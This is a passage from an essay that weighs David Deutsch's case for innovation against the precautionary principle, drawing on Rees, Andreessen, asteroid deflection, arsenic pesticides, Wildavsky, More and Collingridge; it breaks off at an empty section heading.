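Deutsch also argues that anyone who wants to stop at existing technology has to assume that it can deal with whatever happens next. A fallibilist cannot assume this, because present knowledge may have dangerous gaps and present wealth may be far too small. Deutsch therefore regards blind pessimism as a kind of blind optimism, since the pessimist acts as if nothing people already do could lead to disaster.

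Deutsch objects to sustainability on similar grounds. According to the physicist Howard Barnum (2012), in his review *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch argues that new problems will always arise, so if a society aims to stay the same, the resulting stasis will lead to death. Barnum finds many of the book's conclusions sweeping and cites this as an example.

The argument is sound against a general halt to innovation, but much weaker against a restriction on one activity. Suppose a government forbids experiments that make influenza viruses more contagious, and spends the money on vaccine research instead. It is paying for new knowledge because it thinks present knowledge is inadequate.

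Deutsch could reply that nobody knows which research will produce the next remedy. In the 1960s, biologists who were not thinking about epidemics found a heat-loving bacterium in Yellowstone's hot springs. Laboratories later used one of its enzymes to copy DNA, which made a standard test for viruses possible. So any ban might prevent a discovery that nobody can foresee. But the vaccine research might also lead to unexpected discoveries. Unless there is reason to expect more of them from the forbidden experiments, the unknown benefits on the two sides roughly cancel out, and the government can decide based on the known hazard.

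Deutsch applies the argument to climate change. He told Horgan that geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, is "essential, unavoidable", and that reducing carbon dioxide emissions should come third, after geoengineering and measures that soften the effects of the climate on people. This fits his general view, because the ability to control the climate might help against a change from any cause, while lower emissions would not help if the cause were something else. But a full-scale attempt to cool the planet would affect every country at once. If the weather in one region then got worse, scientists would struggle to tell whether the cooling was responsible, because they would have no unaltered Earth for comparison. Such an attempt would be close to the kind of reform that Popper thought nobody could learn from, so his followers have a reason to do much more small-scale research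 first.

### Turning the principle on itself

Deutsch's most ingenious argument is that anyone who applies the precautionary principle consistently should favor innovation. He presents it as a series of questions, which amount to these steps.

1. Under the precautionary principle, people should do only what they know to be safe.
2. In the past, innovation would always have served societies better than caution.
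3. Nobody can be sure that present-day civilization is an exception to that pattern.
4. So the principle requires people to keep to the policy that would always have worked, which is innovation.

He adds that in emergencies it would even require blind optimism about the benefits of new knowledge.

The argument assumes that the future will resemble the past in the relevant way. This is a strange assumption for Deutsch, who, like Popper, denies that anyone can infer what will happen from what has happened so far. Barnum calls this denial "deeply problematic" if it means that evidence cannot make a general law more probable. Someone who agrees with Barnum may use the historical record as evidence, but then has to ask how similar the cases are. Earlier societies could not build anything that might kill people on every continent, so their experience is weak evidence about technologies that could.

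Deutsch's best defence is that he is arguing from his opponents' premise. They trust what has stood the test of time, and he only points out that caution has failed that test. This is a legitimate way to argue, but it only casts doubt on his opponents' rule without showing that innovation is the right policy.

His opponents can also apply step 3 to innovation. Nobody can be sure that the next innovation will not be an exception to the pattern of past successes, so the principle forbids that too. For example, nobody knows that it would be safe to release mosquitoes with an engineered gene that would spread through the wild population and wipe out a species that carries malaria. But malaria kills hundreds of thousands of people every year, so keeping the mosquitoes is not safe either, and a rule against everything not known to be safe forbids both options.

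In *Precautions & nature*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that the regulation required by the strong precautionary principle always creates risks of its own, so the principle "leads in no direction at all". His conclusion is better supported than Deutsch's because it does not depend on any claim about past civilizations. However, it gives less support to Deutsch's case for innovation, because a principle that gives no direction does not favor innovation either.

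Deutsch could drop the appeal to the past and rely instead on the explanation that unforeseen problems will always require new knowledge. That is a good reason to value innovation, and it doesn't assume that the future resembles the past. But it was already a step in his main argument, so applying the precautionary principle to itself adds nothing. The self-application argument also doesn't count against the principle that Read defends, which applies only to threats whose harm could be indefinitely bad.

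### The exchange with Rees

In *Our Final Century* (2003), Rees warned that small groups or even individuals would soon be able to kill enormous numbers of people, for instance with engineered diseases. He also feared laboratory accidents, and compared the situation to Russian roulette. Even if each catastrophe is unlikely, people face the risk again with every advance and need to be unlucky only once.

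Deutsch replies that a player of Russian roulette cannot change the odds by thinking, whereas the future of civilization depends on what people think and do. This is true, but Rees can accept it. A doctor tells a smoker his chances of getting lung cancer in the hope that he will lower them by giving up smoking.

Rees also thinks that a single catastrophe could end progress forever, so the possible harm from an invention outweighs its benefits. Deutsch answers that an innovation can do only finite harm as long as it does not destroy the growth of knowledge, whereas the good it does may be unlimited. But Rees fears that it will destroy the growth of knowledge. Deutsch excludes that case in passing, and so he assumes that the correcting process will survive (premise 6), which is what his argument most needs to establish.

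Deutsch's other, more substantial reply is that pessimists have often claimed that an exceptionally dangerous moment has arrived, and that Rees is doing the same. Rees does make that claim. In a talk published by the UK Parliament, he said that Earth has existed for 45 million centuries and that this one is special because, for the first time, one species has the planet's future in its hands. Deutsch objects that fire and the sword were enough to destroy many earlier civilizations.

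Rees has the stronger argument in this exchange. When Sparta defeated Athens in 404 BC, other Greeks kept reading and copying Athenian books, and farmers in Egypt and Persia hardly noticed. Fire and war destroyed civilizations one at a time, but if a disaster struck every country at once, there might be no neighbours to preserve what people had learned. In Deutsch's favour, far more people now hold knowledge, and in far more copies, so a disaster would have to be extremely thorough to destroy it. Whether knowledge would survive depends on the particular hazard, and neither man can settle that by a general argument.

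The two debated publicly in London on 15 October 2015. According to BSECS's *Optimism, Knowledge and the Future of Enlightenment* (2015), the hosts were the Royal Society of Arts (RSA), the British Museum and King's College London. The RSA said in its announcement that a new emphasis on risk was challenging the Enlightenment's optimism about knowledge, and mentioned leading scientists' and entrepreneurs' concerns about AI. According to the summary in organism.earth's *Optimism, Knowledge, and the Future of Enlightenment* (2015), Deutsch argued that all problems stem from a lack of knowledge, while Rees was optimistic about technology but pessimistic about politics. A month later Rees lectured at Oxford on the major risks of new technology. The Oxford Martin School (2015) said in its announcement that he considered the next few decades critical to the fate of humanity.

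Both men therefore expect a great deal from science. CSER's *sunday times interview martin rees* reports that Rees worries little about asteroids, because the chance of a strike is known and very low, and that he regards human ingenuity as the biggest threat. Deutsch would point out that only ingenuity could deflect an asteroid, and both men can be right.

Deutsch and Rees disagree more deeply about politics. Deutsch regards bad government as another result of ignorance, here about how to design institutions. Rees can accept this and still argue that people are learning to make dangerous things faster than they are learning to govern them, which is a reason to slow some of the dangerous work in the meantime. Deutsch's strongest answer would be that people learn to govern a technology mainly by living with it, as investigators made flying safer by studying crashes. But each crash killed a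 limited number of people and left the investigators alive, and nobody would want to learn about engineered diseases in the same way.

### Andreessen's manifesto

The American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) argues for a much harder-line version of this position in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. He lists Deutsch among more than fifty "patron saints" of his movement and quotes him as saying that "we have a duty to be optimistic", an idea Deutsch credits to Popper.

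Deutsch thinks precaution is a mistake. Andreessen calls it an enemy and "deeply immoral", and says it would have prevented virtually all progress since people first harnessed fire. He also replaces Deutsch's "knowledge" with technology, declaring that more technology can solve any material problem. Deutsch's term includes knowledge of morals and institutions, so Deutsch can say that a problem needs better laws more than better machines.

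Andreessen goes furthest on AI. He believes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and that letting people die whom AI would have saved is "a form of murder". By Deutsch's standard the first claim is a prophecy, because nobody knows what people would have discovered with AI they did not build. Andreessen could reply that he does not need to know this, because if AI is likely to prevent many car crashes, delaying it is likely to lead to more deaths, even if nobody can say who would die.

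That reasoning is sensible, but it does not support the word "any". Suppose a new driving system would prevent 10,000 deaths a year but has a hidden fault that would cause 15,000 deaths in its first year. If a year of testing would reveal the fault, releasing the system at once would lead to 5,000 more deaths than waiting. Someone who counts the likely deaths from delay also has to count the likely deaths from haste. The charge of murder is even less justified, because a regulator who delays a product to test it does not intend to kill anyone.

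Andreessen lists "existential risk", "tech ethics", "trust and safety" and "risk management" among the labels for a "mass demoralization campaign" against technology. A fallibilist should find this alarming, since people in these fields are supposed to look for errors. In the summary of his chapter, Deutsch writes that the most important knowledge in an optimistic civilization's institutions is "knowledge of how to detect and eliminate errors". On a charitable reading, Andreessen means only that some people use these labels to promote bad ideas. He says he believes in testing ideas empirically, and he relies on markets to punish sellers who fail to learn. But when a harm is slow, like that of the food preservative, buyers cannot punish the seller in time. Andreessen also gives readers no way to tell good risk management from bad.

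Andreessen's best case is nuclear power. He claims that the precautionary principle was invented to stop it, although the principle is usually traced to German environmental law. But where utilities burned coal because the public feared reactors, air pollution killed people whom nuclear power would have spared. Precaution against a new danger prolonged an old one, as one would expect from Deutsch's argument about present knowledge. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) judged that Andreessen would have made a powerful argument about the risks of slowing innovation if he had stopped before his list of enemies. The argument would have been stronger if he had also weighed the risks of going ahead.

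### Deutsch on regulating AI

Deutsch has continued to argue about AI in interviews. Arjun Khemani's podcast interview *David Deutsch* includes a section titled "The dangers of regulating AI". This emphasis is consistent with his book, in which the overlooked danger usually comes from holding back. The host of *David Deutsch on AGI, Alignment and Existential Risk* says that Deutsch believes artificial general intelligences (AGIs) will pose no greater risk than humans. The host asked for the interview because this view puzzled him.

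The belief follows from how Deutsch defines a person. He thinks that anything able to create new explanations is a person, and that there is only one kind of person, so an AGI would have the same basic abilities as a human being. But human beings can be very dangerous, and societies use laws, courts and police to restrain those who harm others. So even if Deutsch is right about AGIs, his view counts more against controlling what they may think than against regulating what they may do. It also gives no reason to leave an AI system unregulated if it cannot create explanations, because by his definition such a system is a tool. To argue against regulating tools, he has to rely on his general case against precaution, which is weakest against safeguards aimed at a particular suspected harm.

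## Soluble in principle and solved in time

Deutsch bases his optimism on the claim that only the laws of nature or a lack of knowledge can stop people from turning one thing into another. This may well be true, but a remedy that arrives too late does not help the people it might have saved. Anyone who defends a risky project on these grounds therefore also needs a reason to expect the remedy in time.

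### The dichotomy and its proof

In a passage quoted in *Travelling at the speed of light*, Deutsch begins by sorting physical transformations into three kinds. Some, such as sending a message faster than light, never happen because a law of nature forbids them. Others, such as stars forming out of hydrogen, happen spontaneously. The rest, such as turning raw materials into a radio telescope, are possible but happen only where somebody has the necessary knowledge. Genes can also hold knowledge in Deutsch's sense, which is how a seed turns air and water into a tree. He concludes that every transformation is either forbidden by the laws of nature or "achievable, given the right knowledge", and calls this a "momentous dichotomy".

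His proof, which *Book Review* quotes in full, works by contradiction.

1. Suppose that no law of nature forbids a certain transformation, but that no technology could ever achieve it, whatever people knew.
2. The failure of every attempt would then be a regularity in nature, which people could test.
3. Every regularity in nature has an explanation.
4. The explanation of this one would be a law of nature, or a consequence of one.
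5. So the laws of nature would forbid the transformation after all, which contradicts the supposition.

The argument depends mostly on step 3. As a fallibilist, Deutsch cannot claim to be certain of it, but scientists generally work as if it were true, and it is a reasonable conjecture.

The proof also leaves open whether human beings could acquire that knowledge. Some of it may be as far beyond people as trigonometry is beyond a chimpanzee. Deutsch argues separately that it is not, because he thinks a brain is a general-purpose computer and all such computers can perform the same computations with enough memory and time. People can extend their memory with writing and machines, but enough time is harder to get in an emergency.

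In *Constructor Theory*, Deutsch (2012) gives a more technical version of the dichotomy. He calls a task possible if the laws of nature set no limit, short of perfection, on how accurately and reliably something could perform it. If nobody ever performs it, he writes, that "may just be an accidental regularity". *Constructor Theory of Probability* (2015) likewise states that a task's being possible "does not imply that it will happen", because perhaps nobody will ever build a device to perform it.

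### Two surgeons on an island

In *Surviving the Cosmos*, an episode of his podcast, the writer Sam Harris (2016) asked Deutsch whether the dichotomy was just a clever tautology. He compared it to the ontological argument, which defines God as the most perfect possible being and infers that God exists because existing is more perfect than not existing. Harris said the same reasoning would let him prove the existence of the perfect chocolate mousse.

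Deutsch replied that the ontological argument rests on the unstated assumption that perfection entails existence, whereas his argument explains something. If people could never leave the solar system, for example, a law of nature would have to set some limit, perhaps at 1,000 times the Earth's distance from the sun. A limit without an explanation would be a kind of supernatural control. This is a good answer. The dichotomy is not true by definition, because we can easily describe a world in which every rocket fails at a certain distance for no reason.

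Harris's other example is more troublesome. He and Deutsch are on an island with a friend who has appendicitis. Both are competent surgeons who know exactly how to remove an appendix, and no law of nature forbids it. But they have no instruments, and everything on the island has the consistency of soft cheese, so the friend will die. Deutsch agreed that in such a case "no knowledge present on that island could save the person", because no knowledge could turn those materials into instruments. He compared it to reaching the nearest star within a year, which the speed of light rules out for anyone starting from Earth. In his view, the laws of nature still impose these restrictions, on people who happen to be in particular times and places.

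The dichotomy still holds, but only because the task has changed. Removing an appendix is achievable, but removing this one by tomorrow with what is available on the island is physically impossible. Deutsch's statement in his book covers both tasks, since it includes transformations "in a given time with given resources", but people cannot use it to determine which kind of task they are facing.

Deutsch draws a similar distinction in his technical paper. He calls a task "pharaonic" if it includes obtaining all the tools and materials, after the pharaoh who made the Israelites find their own materials for bricks. He acknowledges that whether such a task is possible depends partly on local conditions. Emergencies usually present tasks of this kind, because people have to start with whatever they have.

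The island also looks like a counterexample to the principle of optimism. The friend's death is an evil, and the surgeons lacked no surgical knowledge. Deutsch can answer that they lacked other knowledge earlier, since they would have packed a scalpel if they had known what was coming. He does say that people fail because they "did not know enough, in time". But that knowledge could only have helped before the voyage. Deutsch accepts that some evils can be insuperable in the short run, and calls them "parochial" because they depend on local circumstances, but they can still be fatal.

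### Three claims about solubility

People often use "problems are soluble" to mean one of three things. Let a problem *p* be an evil that the laws of physics do not in general forbid us to remove, and let its deadline *d(p)* be the last moment at which someone could find a remedy in time to use it. S(*k*, *p*) means that knowledge *k* would solve *p* if people had it soon enough, and F(*k*, *t*) means that someone finds *k* at time *t*.

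- Solubility: ∀*p* ∃*k* S(*k*, *p*). For every problem, there is some knowledge that would solve it.
- Discovery: ∀*p* ∃*k* ∃*t* [S(*k*, *p*) ∧ F(*k*, *t*)]. For every problem, someone at some time finds knowledge of that kind.
- Timely discovery: ∀*p* ∃*k* ∃*t* [S(*k*, *p*) ∧ F(*k*, *t*) ∧ *t* ≤ *d(p)*]. For every problem, someone finds it before the deadline.

A problem can be soluble without ever being solved, and it can be solved too late. Suppose that a new infection kills everyone who catches it within a month, and that a certain drug would cure it, but chemists don't discover the drug until 2060. A patient who falls ill in 2040 dies before the discovery. If the infection instead kills every human being before 2060, nobody ever discovers the drug, even though it would have cured the infection.

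Even when the description of a problem includes its deadline, the problem can be soluble in principle and not be solved in time. Deutsch includes the deadline when he writes that either the laws of physics forbid eliminating an evil in the time and with the resources available, or there is a way of doing it. But people may not know the way. Sailors died of scurvy for centuries although lemons would have cured them. So people can miss a deadline because nothing could have worked in the time they had, as on the island, or because nobody thought of what would have worked.

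Deutsch claims only that problems are soluble. He told Harris that there is "no guarantee that civilization will survive", though it can. He also thinks that discovery failed for almost all of human existence because static societies kept people from using their creativity, and he said that this could happen again. In *David Deutsch on How To Think About The Future*, a forum discussion of one of his talks, a defender likewise says that people can live happily ever after if they learn how, but that optimism "does not predict that they will". A critic in the same discussion complains that this kind of optimism does not help much with existential risks, which is a fair complaint from someone trying to decide which risks to run.

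### An incoming asteroid

An asteroid on course to hit the Earth is a useful test case, because hardly anyone doubts that deflecting one is physically possible. Astronomers first have to find it and calculate its orbit. Engineers then need a spacecraft that can reach it and some idea of how its mass and structure will affect its response to a collision. After the collision, the asteroid takes time to drift off its old course.

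In September 2022 NASA tried this with the Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART), crashing a spacecraft of about 570 kilograms into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that orbits a larger one called Didymos. Before the collision, each orbit took 11 hours and 55 minutes. According to *NASA's asteroid-smashing DART spacecraft hit so hard*, the aim was to shorten the orbit by at least 73 seconds. *A change of the rotation period of asteroid (65803) Didymos* (2026) gives a refined estimate of 33.240 ± 0.024 minutes for the reduction, about 27 times the minimum.

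The collision had much less effect on the pair's path around the sun. *Direct detection of an asteroid's heliocentric deflection* (2026) puts the change in their speed at 11.7 micrometres per second. NASA's Thomas Statler said that "given enough time, even a tiny change can grow to a significant deflection".

Deflecting an asteroid can take a very long time. A push along its direction of travel changes how long each orbit takes, so the asteroid gets further ahead of or behind schedule each time round. Over several orbits, the shift is roughly three times the change in speed multiplied by the time elapsed. For Didymos this comes to about 1.1 kilometres a year. If Didymos had been heading for the middle of the Earth, it would have had to shift by at least the Earth's radius, about 6,400 kilometres, to miss, and that would have taken nearly 6,000 years.

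Dimorphos is much lighter than Didymos, and the change in its orbit implies that the collision altered its speed by about 2.7 millimetres per second. The same rule gives a rough idea of what it would take to deflect an asteroid the size of Dimorphos travelling alone.

| Years between push and predicted impact | Change in speed needed (mm per second) | DART-sized pushes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.3 | 1 |
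| 25 | 2.7 | 1 |
| 10 | 6.7 | 3 |
| 5 | 13.5 | 5 |

These figures ignore the Earth's gravity, which would pull in some near misses, so a real mission would need a wider margin. An asteroid ten times as wide would have about a thousand times the mass, and a single DART would have to hit it about 25,000 years before it was due to reach the Earth.

The laws of physics and the state of engineering are the same in every row of the table, and only the warning time differs. Some comets may give hardly any warning. Christianity Today's *Near-Earth Objects, Part 3* reports that long-period comets are practically invisible until they pass Jupiter, which would leave about nine months before a possible impact. DART took ten months just to fly to its target, so a spacecraft for such a comet would have to be built before anyone had seen the comet.

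This makes it easy to start too late. *Heaven Can't Wait* (Marks, 2015) begins its critique of planetary defence policy with the head of NASA telling Congress that an impact was not something to "worry about in the near term". This was a reasonable forecast, since a devastating impact in the next few years was very unlikely, but it was a poor guide to when to start preparing.

DART also did not settle how to deflect other asteroids. The European spacecraft Hera reached the pair in late 2026. The Russian-language report *Зонд Hera приблизлся к астероиду Диморф и показал новые детальные снимки* (2026) describes its first findings, which include a crater across the whole width of Dimorphos, a flattened side and hundreds of previously unknown boulders in orbit. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *ESA's Hera spacecraft captures images of asteroid impact crater* (2026) explains that researchers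 still need the mass of Dimorphos to work out how much momentum the collision transferred and how other asteroids might respond. The orbit also seems to have shortened by about another 30 seconds in the weeks after the collision, which remains unexplained. *Gravitational scattering of ejecta in the Didymos system cannot explain the evolution* (2025) rejects the proposed explanation that Dimorphos was flinging debris out of the system.

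Knowledge also has to reach the people who could use it. In 2008 astronomers spotted a small asteroid less than a day before it exploded over northern Sudan. Christianity Today recounts that the United States had no formal relations with Sudan, and that nobody managed to contact anyone there in time. The explosion was harmless.

DART still supports Deutsch's view. People created the knowledge before they needed it, and they did so carefully. They chose an asteroid held by the gravity of Didymos, so that it would not fly off towards the Earth if something went wrong.

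### The talking horse and the duty of optimism

Deutsch's prisoner has promised to teach the king's horse to talk within a year. Deutsch says there are infinitely many ways the prisoner might save himself, and even small chances can add up. If there were 20 independent ways, each with a 5% chance of working, the prisoner's chance of surviving would be 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

But an infinite list does not guarantee a good chance of survival. If the most promising way has a 10% chance and each of the others has half the chance of the one before it, the chances add up to 20%, so the prisoner has at least an 80% chance of dying however long the list is. Deutsch would object that nobody can know the odds of an idea that nobody has had. He may be right, but then he cannot say the odds are good either.

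The prisoner first gains a year. He can learn, escape or change the king's mind only because he has postponed his execution, which is irreversible. Some advocates of precaution recommend much the same kind of delay, and the story supports them as much as it supports Deutsch. It is an unusually easy case for them, though, because the prisoner loses nothing by waiting.

Deutsch applies Popper's duty of optimism to civilization in particular. In *The Myth of the Framework*, Popper connected this duty with the openness of the future. He argued that everyone helps determine what happens, so everyone shares responsibility for it and should fight for a better world instead of prophesying evil.

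This is most plausible as a duty to act, because nobody can have a duty to believe, regardless of what telescopes show, that a comet will miss the Earth. A doctor who thinks her patient has a one in ten chance of surviving can do everything possible to save him and still tell his family the odds. An engineer who warns that a dam is about to burst isn't prophesying evil in Popper's sense, because she hopes someone will repair the dam and prove her wrong.

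Deutsch adds that a hard problem is not necessarily unlikely to be solved, because mathematicians solve hard problems all the time. This is true and a useful corrective to despair. But mathematicians who fail can usually leave the problem to their successors.

### What solubility can justify

If a problem is soluble, people should not give up on it merely because every attempt so far has failed. *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* rightly argues that the point of Deutsch's claim that problems are soluble is that no barrier prevents us from solving them. Many people believe research cannot change ageing, and if no law of physics requires ageing, they are mistaken. Research on ageing may still be a bad use of a particular budget. After a disaster, solubility is also a reason to ask what people would have needed to know to prevent it.

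Even if all problems are soluble, it does not follow that anyone should accept a particular risk. *Assessing the Risks of Dual-Use SSSB Deflection*, an essay on small solar system bodies (SSSBs), quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's warning that methods for deflecting asteroids away from the Earth can also deflect them towards it. Suppose a company wants to steer a small asteroid into orbit around the Earth and mine it. A regulator asks what would happen if the steering failed, and the company's director replies that all problems are soluble.

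Her reply would be just as true of a plan that left ten years to correct a mistake as of one that left ten days. It would also be true of the problems caused by cancelling the project, since people can find other ways to obtain metals. Because it holds equally for every option, it is no reason to choose one over another. The regulator needs to know how soon someone would notice an error, how long the correction would take and whether anyone has the means to make it. If an error would allow no second attempt, the correction has to be ready beforehand.

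### Delay has deadlines too

Deutsch's strong reply is that people who hold back can also miss a deadline. A disease goes on killing until someone finds a cure. An undetected asteroid keeps approaching while a committee deliberates. Suppose that engineers need 20 years to develop a way of deflecting a large asteroid, and that they must have it ready within 25. If new regulations slow their work by 30%, they will need almost 29 years and will be too late. The officials' caution would then cause deaths, even if they had never approved anything dangerous.

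Anyone who recommends waiting has to meet the same test as anyone who recommends going ahead. An official who says a new medicine can wait should be able to say roughly how many patients will die in the meantime, and advocates of precaution too often leave out this estimate.

The harm done by waiting varies enormously, however. The arrival of asteroids does not depend on what people will think of next, so by Deutsch's distinction an estimate of how often they strike is a prediction and not a prophecy. Astronomers estimate that an asteroid at least a kilometre wide hits the Earth about once in 500,000 years. If building a defence were delayed by ten years, the chance of such an asteroid hitting during the delay would be about 1 in 50,000. The actual chance is lower, because astronomers have already found most of the large asteroids and know where they are going. A ten-year delay in eradicating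 malaria would lead to millions of deaths.

The breadth of a restriction also matters. A ban on steering asteroids into orbit around the Earth would still let engineers practise steering others, such as Dimorphos. Deutsch's reply is stronger against a general slowdown of research, but even there, faster research would make people safer only if it removed old dangers faster than it created new ones.

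## What trial and error needs in order to correct a mistake

Unlike an incoming asteroid, most mistakes do not give people a date to work towards, and the people who make them may not know that anything is wrong. Five things have to happen for trial and error to correct a mistake.

1. Somebody notices the harm.
2. Somebody traces it to its cause.
3. Both happen before the practice is entrenched, meaning that so much else depends on it that people can hardly give it up.
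4. People can reverse the harm, or at least stop it growing, at a cost they can bear.
5. Somebody is both able and willing to act.

### How the conditions fail

American farmers began spraying crops with arsenic compounds in the second half of the nineteenth century. Morone and Woodhouse (1988), in *Averting Catastrophe*, describe what followed. There were problems with all five conditions.

Beekeepers made their living from their bees, so they soon noticed that the bees were dying. Fewer people had a reason to watch the soil, where arsenic was building up a little each year. Some early tests found cause for concern, but others were more reassuring and got more publicity. People easily miss a harm that grows slowly or affects someone nobody asks. Persuasive evidence against DDT, a later insecticide, took about 25 years to accumulate, and the evidence against lead and asbestos took longer.

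The bees' deaths were easy to trace. Entomologists put a net over a tree with bees inside, sprayed it as usual, and found that a large share of the bees died. By the 1890s, agricultural experts were advising farmers not to spray until the trees had finished blossoming. Human illness is harder to trace because it has many more possible causes. When an epidemic broke out in Philadelphia and southern New Jersey in 1925, newspapers wrongly blamed spray residues on fruit. The false alarm led federal inspectors to check the local apples, and they did find very high residues.

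Arsenic sprays became entrenched because farmers harvested more usable fruit at once, whereas the damage to the soil took decades. By the 1920s the soil in some orchards contained 600 parts of arsenic per million, more than 40 times the natural level, and newly planted trees struggled to survive. Growers could wash arsenic off their fruit but had no way to remove it from the soil. In parts of the Mississippi Valley, arsenic from old sprays was still ruining rice crops in the 1980s.

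Even when people knew about the residues, they did not always act. The US government spent a decade trying to persuade growers to reduce them, with little success. Then a British family fell ill from eating American apples, British newspapers published nearly a thousand cartoons, articles and editorials about it, and the British government threatened to ban American produce. Shippers soon limited the arsenic on fruit for export. Americans kept eating fruit with higher residues than the British allowed, because farmers had a strong lobby in Congress. Both countries had the same knowledge, but only the British government was willing to use it to protect consumers. In the worst case, a mistake kills the people who would have acted on it, and premise 6 fails.

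Morone and Woodhouse still count pesticides as a success for trial and error. They think the long delays slowed learning but did not prevent it, and that Americans in the 1980s had less to fear from pesticides than their parents did. Their reading of the record is fair, but the success depended on arsenic damaging orchards one at a time, so farmers still had other land and scientists still had clean soil for comparison.

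### Wildavsky's case for resilience

Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist at Berkeley, thought that societies usually do better by coping with errors than by trying to prevent them all. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), he calls the first strategy resilience and the second anticipation. A government anticipates when it forbids the sale of a drug that might do harm. A country with an inventive drug industry is resilient, because the industry can respond to diseases that nobody expected.

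His main target was a policy he called trial without error, under which nobody may try anything without an assurance that it will do no harm. According to the essay *Carrying the Fire*, he begins the book with a choice between this policy and trial and error. People learn what is harmful largely by trying things, so trial without error keeps them from gaining the knowledge it requires. They also get no practice in dealing with small failures, and may cope badly with a large one.

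Contemporary Thinkers, a website about political writers, reports two further objections. If a government bans a slightly toxic chemical that people have used for decades, manufacturers may replace it with one that nobody knows much about. And if the law requires everyone to use what experts consider the safest practice, nobody can try a safer one. Suppose a 1990 law required every ship to carry the best lifeboat then on sale. Passengers would be safer in 1991 but might still be using the same design in 2026.

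Wildavsky also argued that wealth protects people. *Risks in the Modern World*, published by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American group that campaigns against regulation, explains that richer people can afford better food, safer neighbourhoods and more visits to the doctor. An expensive regulation makes people poorer and so can cause deaths, and Wildavsky wanted every safety rule to save more people than it kills. This is a good test, but it counts against expensive rules that achieve little rather than against precaution in general, because a cheap rule that prevents many deaths would pass.

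The choice between the two kinds of trial is also less stark than Wildavsky suggests, because a trial can be designed to limit the harm from an error. The entomologists with their net ran a trial in which an error would harm only the bees on one tree. Deutsch's advice to make mistakes in the laboratory whenever possible leads to the same approach.

Wildavsky accepted that anticipation is sometimes better, and thought it worked well when people can predict a danger and know what to do about it. Vaccinating children against measles is a clear case. He also agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent harm on a large scale. Ten years before the book, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978), in *The Prophylactic Presidency*, considered a situation so precarious that "the slightest error could ramify throughout the system to cause catastrophe". People would then need to anticipate the difficulties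 they could not recover from, and could keep reacting to the rest.

He did not think that modern technology had generally put people in that situation. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in March 1979, Wildavsky (1979) wrote a letter to *American Scientist*, *Trial Without Error*, denying that the accident refuted his earlier article "No Risk is the Highest Risk of All". He suggested that people's growing fear of risk came more from themselves than from the world. The radiation that reached people nearby was very slight, which supported his view in one respect.

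Wildavsky's two reasons for anticipating can conflict. Suppose a danger is hard to predict but nobody could recover from it. He would favour resilience because the danger is hard to predict, but resilience is useless if nobody can recover. The dispute over precaution is mostly about dangers that people suspect are of this kind, so his general preference for resilience does not settle it.

### The proactionary principle

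The philosopher Max More, who led the Extropy Institute, a group devoted to improving human beings through technology, went further than Wildavsky. In *The Proactionary Principle* (2005), he proposed replacing the precautionary principle with one that gives people the freedom to innovate and puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to restrict that freedom.

Much of the principle is sensible. Decision makers should disclose how they made their forecasts, listen to everyone affected, and count what people lose when a technology is held back. They should treat natural and technological risks alike. They should also set a date for reviewing each decision, which fits Popper's emphasis on correcting mistakes.

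But it allows restrictions only if the possible harm is both severe and significantly probable. If the activity also has benefits, decision makers should discount the harm according to how feasible it is to adapt. They should deal with proven threats before hypothetical ones, and immediate threats before distant ones. When a technology has mixed effects, More prefers "compensation and remediation instead of prohibition", and he recommends learning by acting as well as anticipating.

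People can remedy a harm only if someone has noticed it and traced its cause, and it is still repairable. They can compensate for it only if the culprit can pay and the victim is still alive. Max More largely takes these conditions for granted. He gives irreversible harms priority over temporary ones, but only when people are choosing between measures against side effects, and the same rule also gives priority to more certain threats. His rules put slow, hidden harms at a disadvantage, because these harms are still hypothetical and distant when people could most easily stop them.

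### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge wanted people to choose technologies whose mistakes they could still correct later. Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, explains why this is hard. People could easily change a technology while it is new, but they do not yet know what it will do. By the time they know, it has become part of the economy, and changing it is "expensive, difficult, and time-consuming", as he wrote in a sentence quoted in Wikipedia's *Collingridge dilemma* (2016).

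The motor car was one of his examples. In the 1900s a British royal commission thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. Nobody could have foreseen smog or the suburbs. By the time people understood these effects, millions had bought houses they could reach only by car.

Collingridge thought that trying to forecast better was hopeless, because a decision about a new technology is a decision under ignorance. A roulette player knows the possible outcomes and their odds, while someone betting on a horse knows the possible outcomes but can only guess at the odds. The royal commission did not even have a list of the possible outcomes, so it could not calculate which policy had the best expected result.

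Collingridge therefore tackled the other half of the dilemma, arguing that if people cannot know a technology's effects early, they should preserve their ability to change it later. He drew on Popper and in effect applied Popper's piecemeal engineering to technology. He advised people to prefer corrigible decisions, whose mistakes they can find quickly and undo with tolerable losses.

He identified several things that make a technology inflexible. One is entrenchment, as with the car. Another is competition, since a firm or country that gives up a technology alone may fall behind its rivals. A third is long lead times, because the owners of a power station that takes ten years to build learn little from it during that time. A fourth is scale, because a few huge projects provide few lessons and each mistake is expensive.

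Corrigibility can be worth paying extra for. Suppose a region expects to need 1,000 megawatts of new electricity, and can build either one large power station for £1,000 million or 20 small ones, one after another, for £60 million each. If the forecast is right, the small stations will cost £1,200 million altogether, which is £200 million more than the large one. If the region turns out to need only half as much, it can stop after ten small stations, having spent £600 million instead of £1,000 million. The small stations therefore cost less on average if the chance of needing only half as much is more than one in three.

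This also reveals a gap in Collingridge's theory. He advises people to pay for corrigibility because they don't know the odds, but how much they should pay depends on those odds. If the small stations cost three times as much, few people would choose them. Like Deutsch, he still needs rough estimates of probability. His rule works best when the corrigible option costs only a little more, or when the possible mistake is so bad that almost any estimate of its probability would justify the expense.

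Mistakes also become harder to correct over time. People build their lives around useful technologies, so a decision that was easy to reverse in its first year may be nearly impossible to reverse in its thirtieth. Someone has to maintain alternatives, for example by supporting a rival product that few customers currently want. Horner, who writes about the ethics of computing, likewise recommends a "fallibilist" method for decisions made under ignorance. Computer systems are a good test of this method because organisations come to depend on them so quickly.

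Collingridge's rule limits a presumption like Deutsch's in much the same way as Popper's method does. If people could not find or undo their mistakes after choosing an option, their ignorance is a reason to choose a different one.

### Trial and error with initial safeguards

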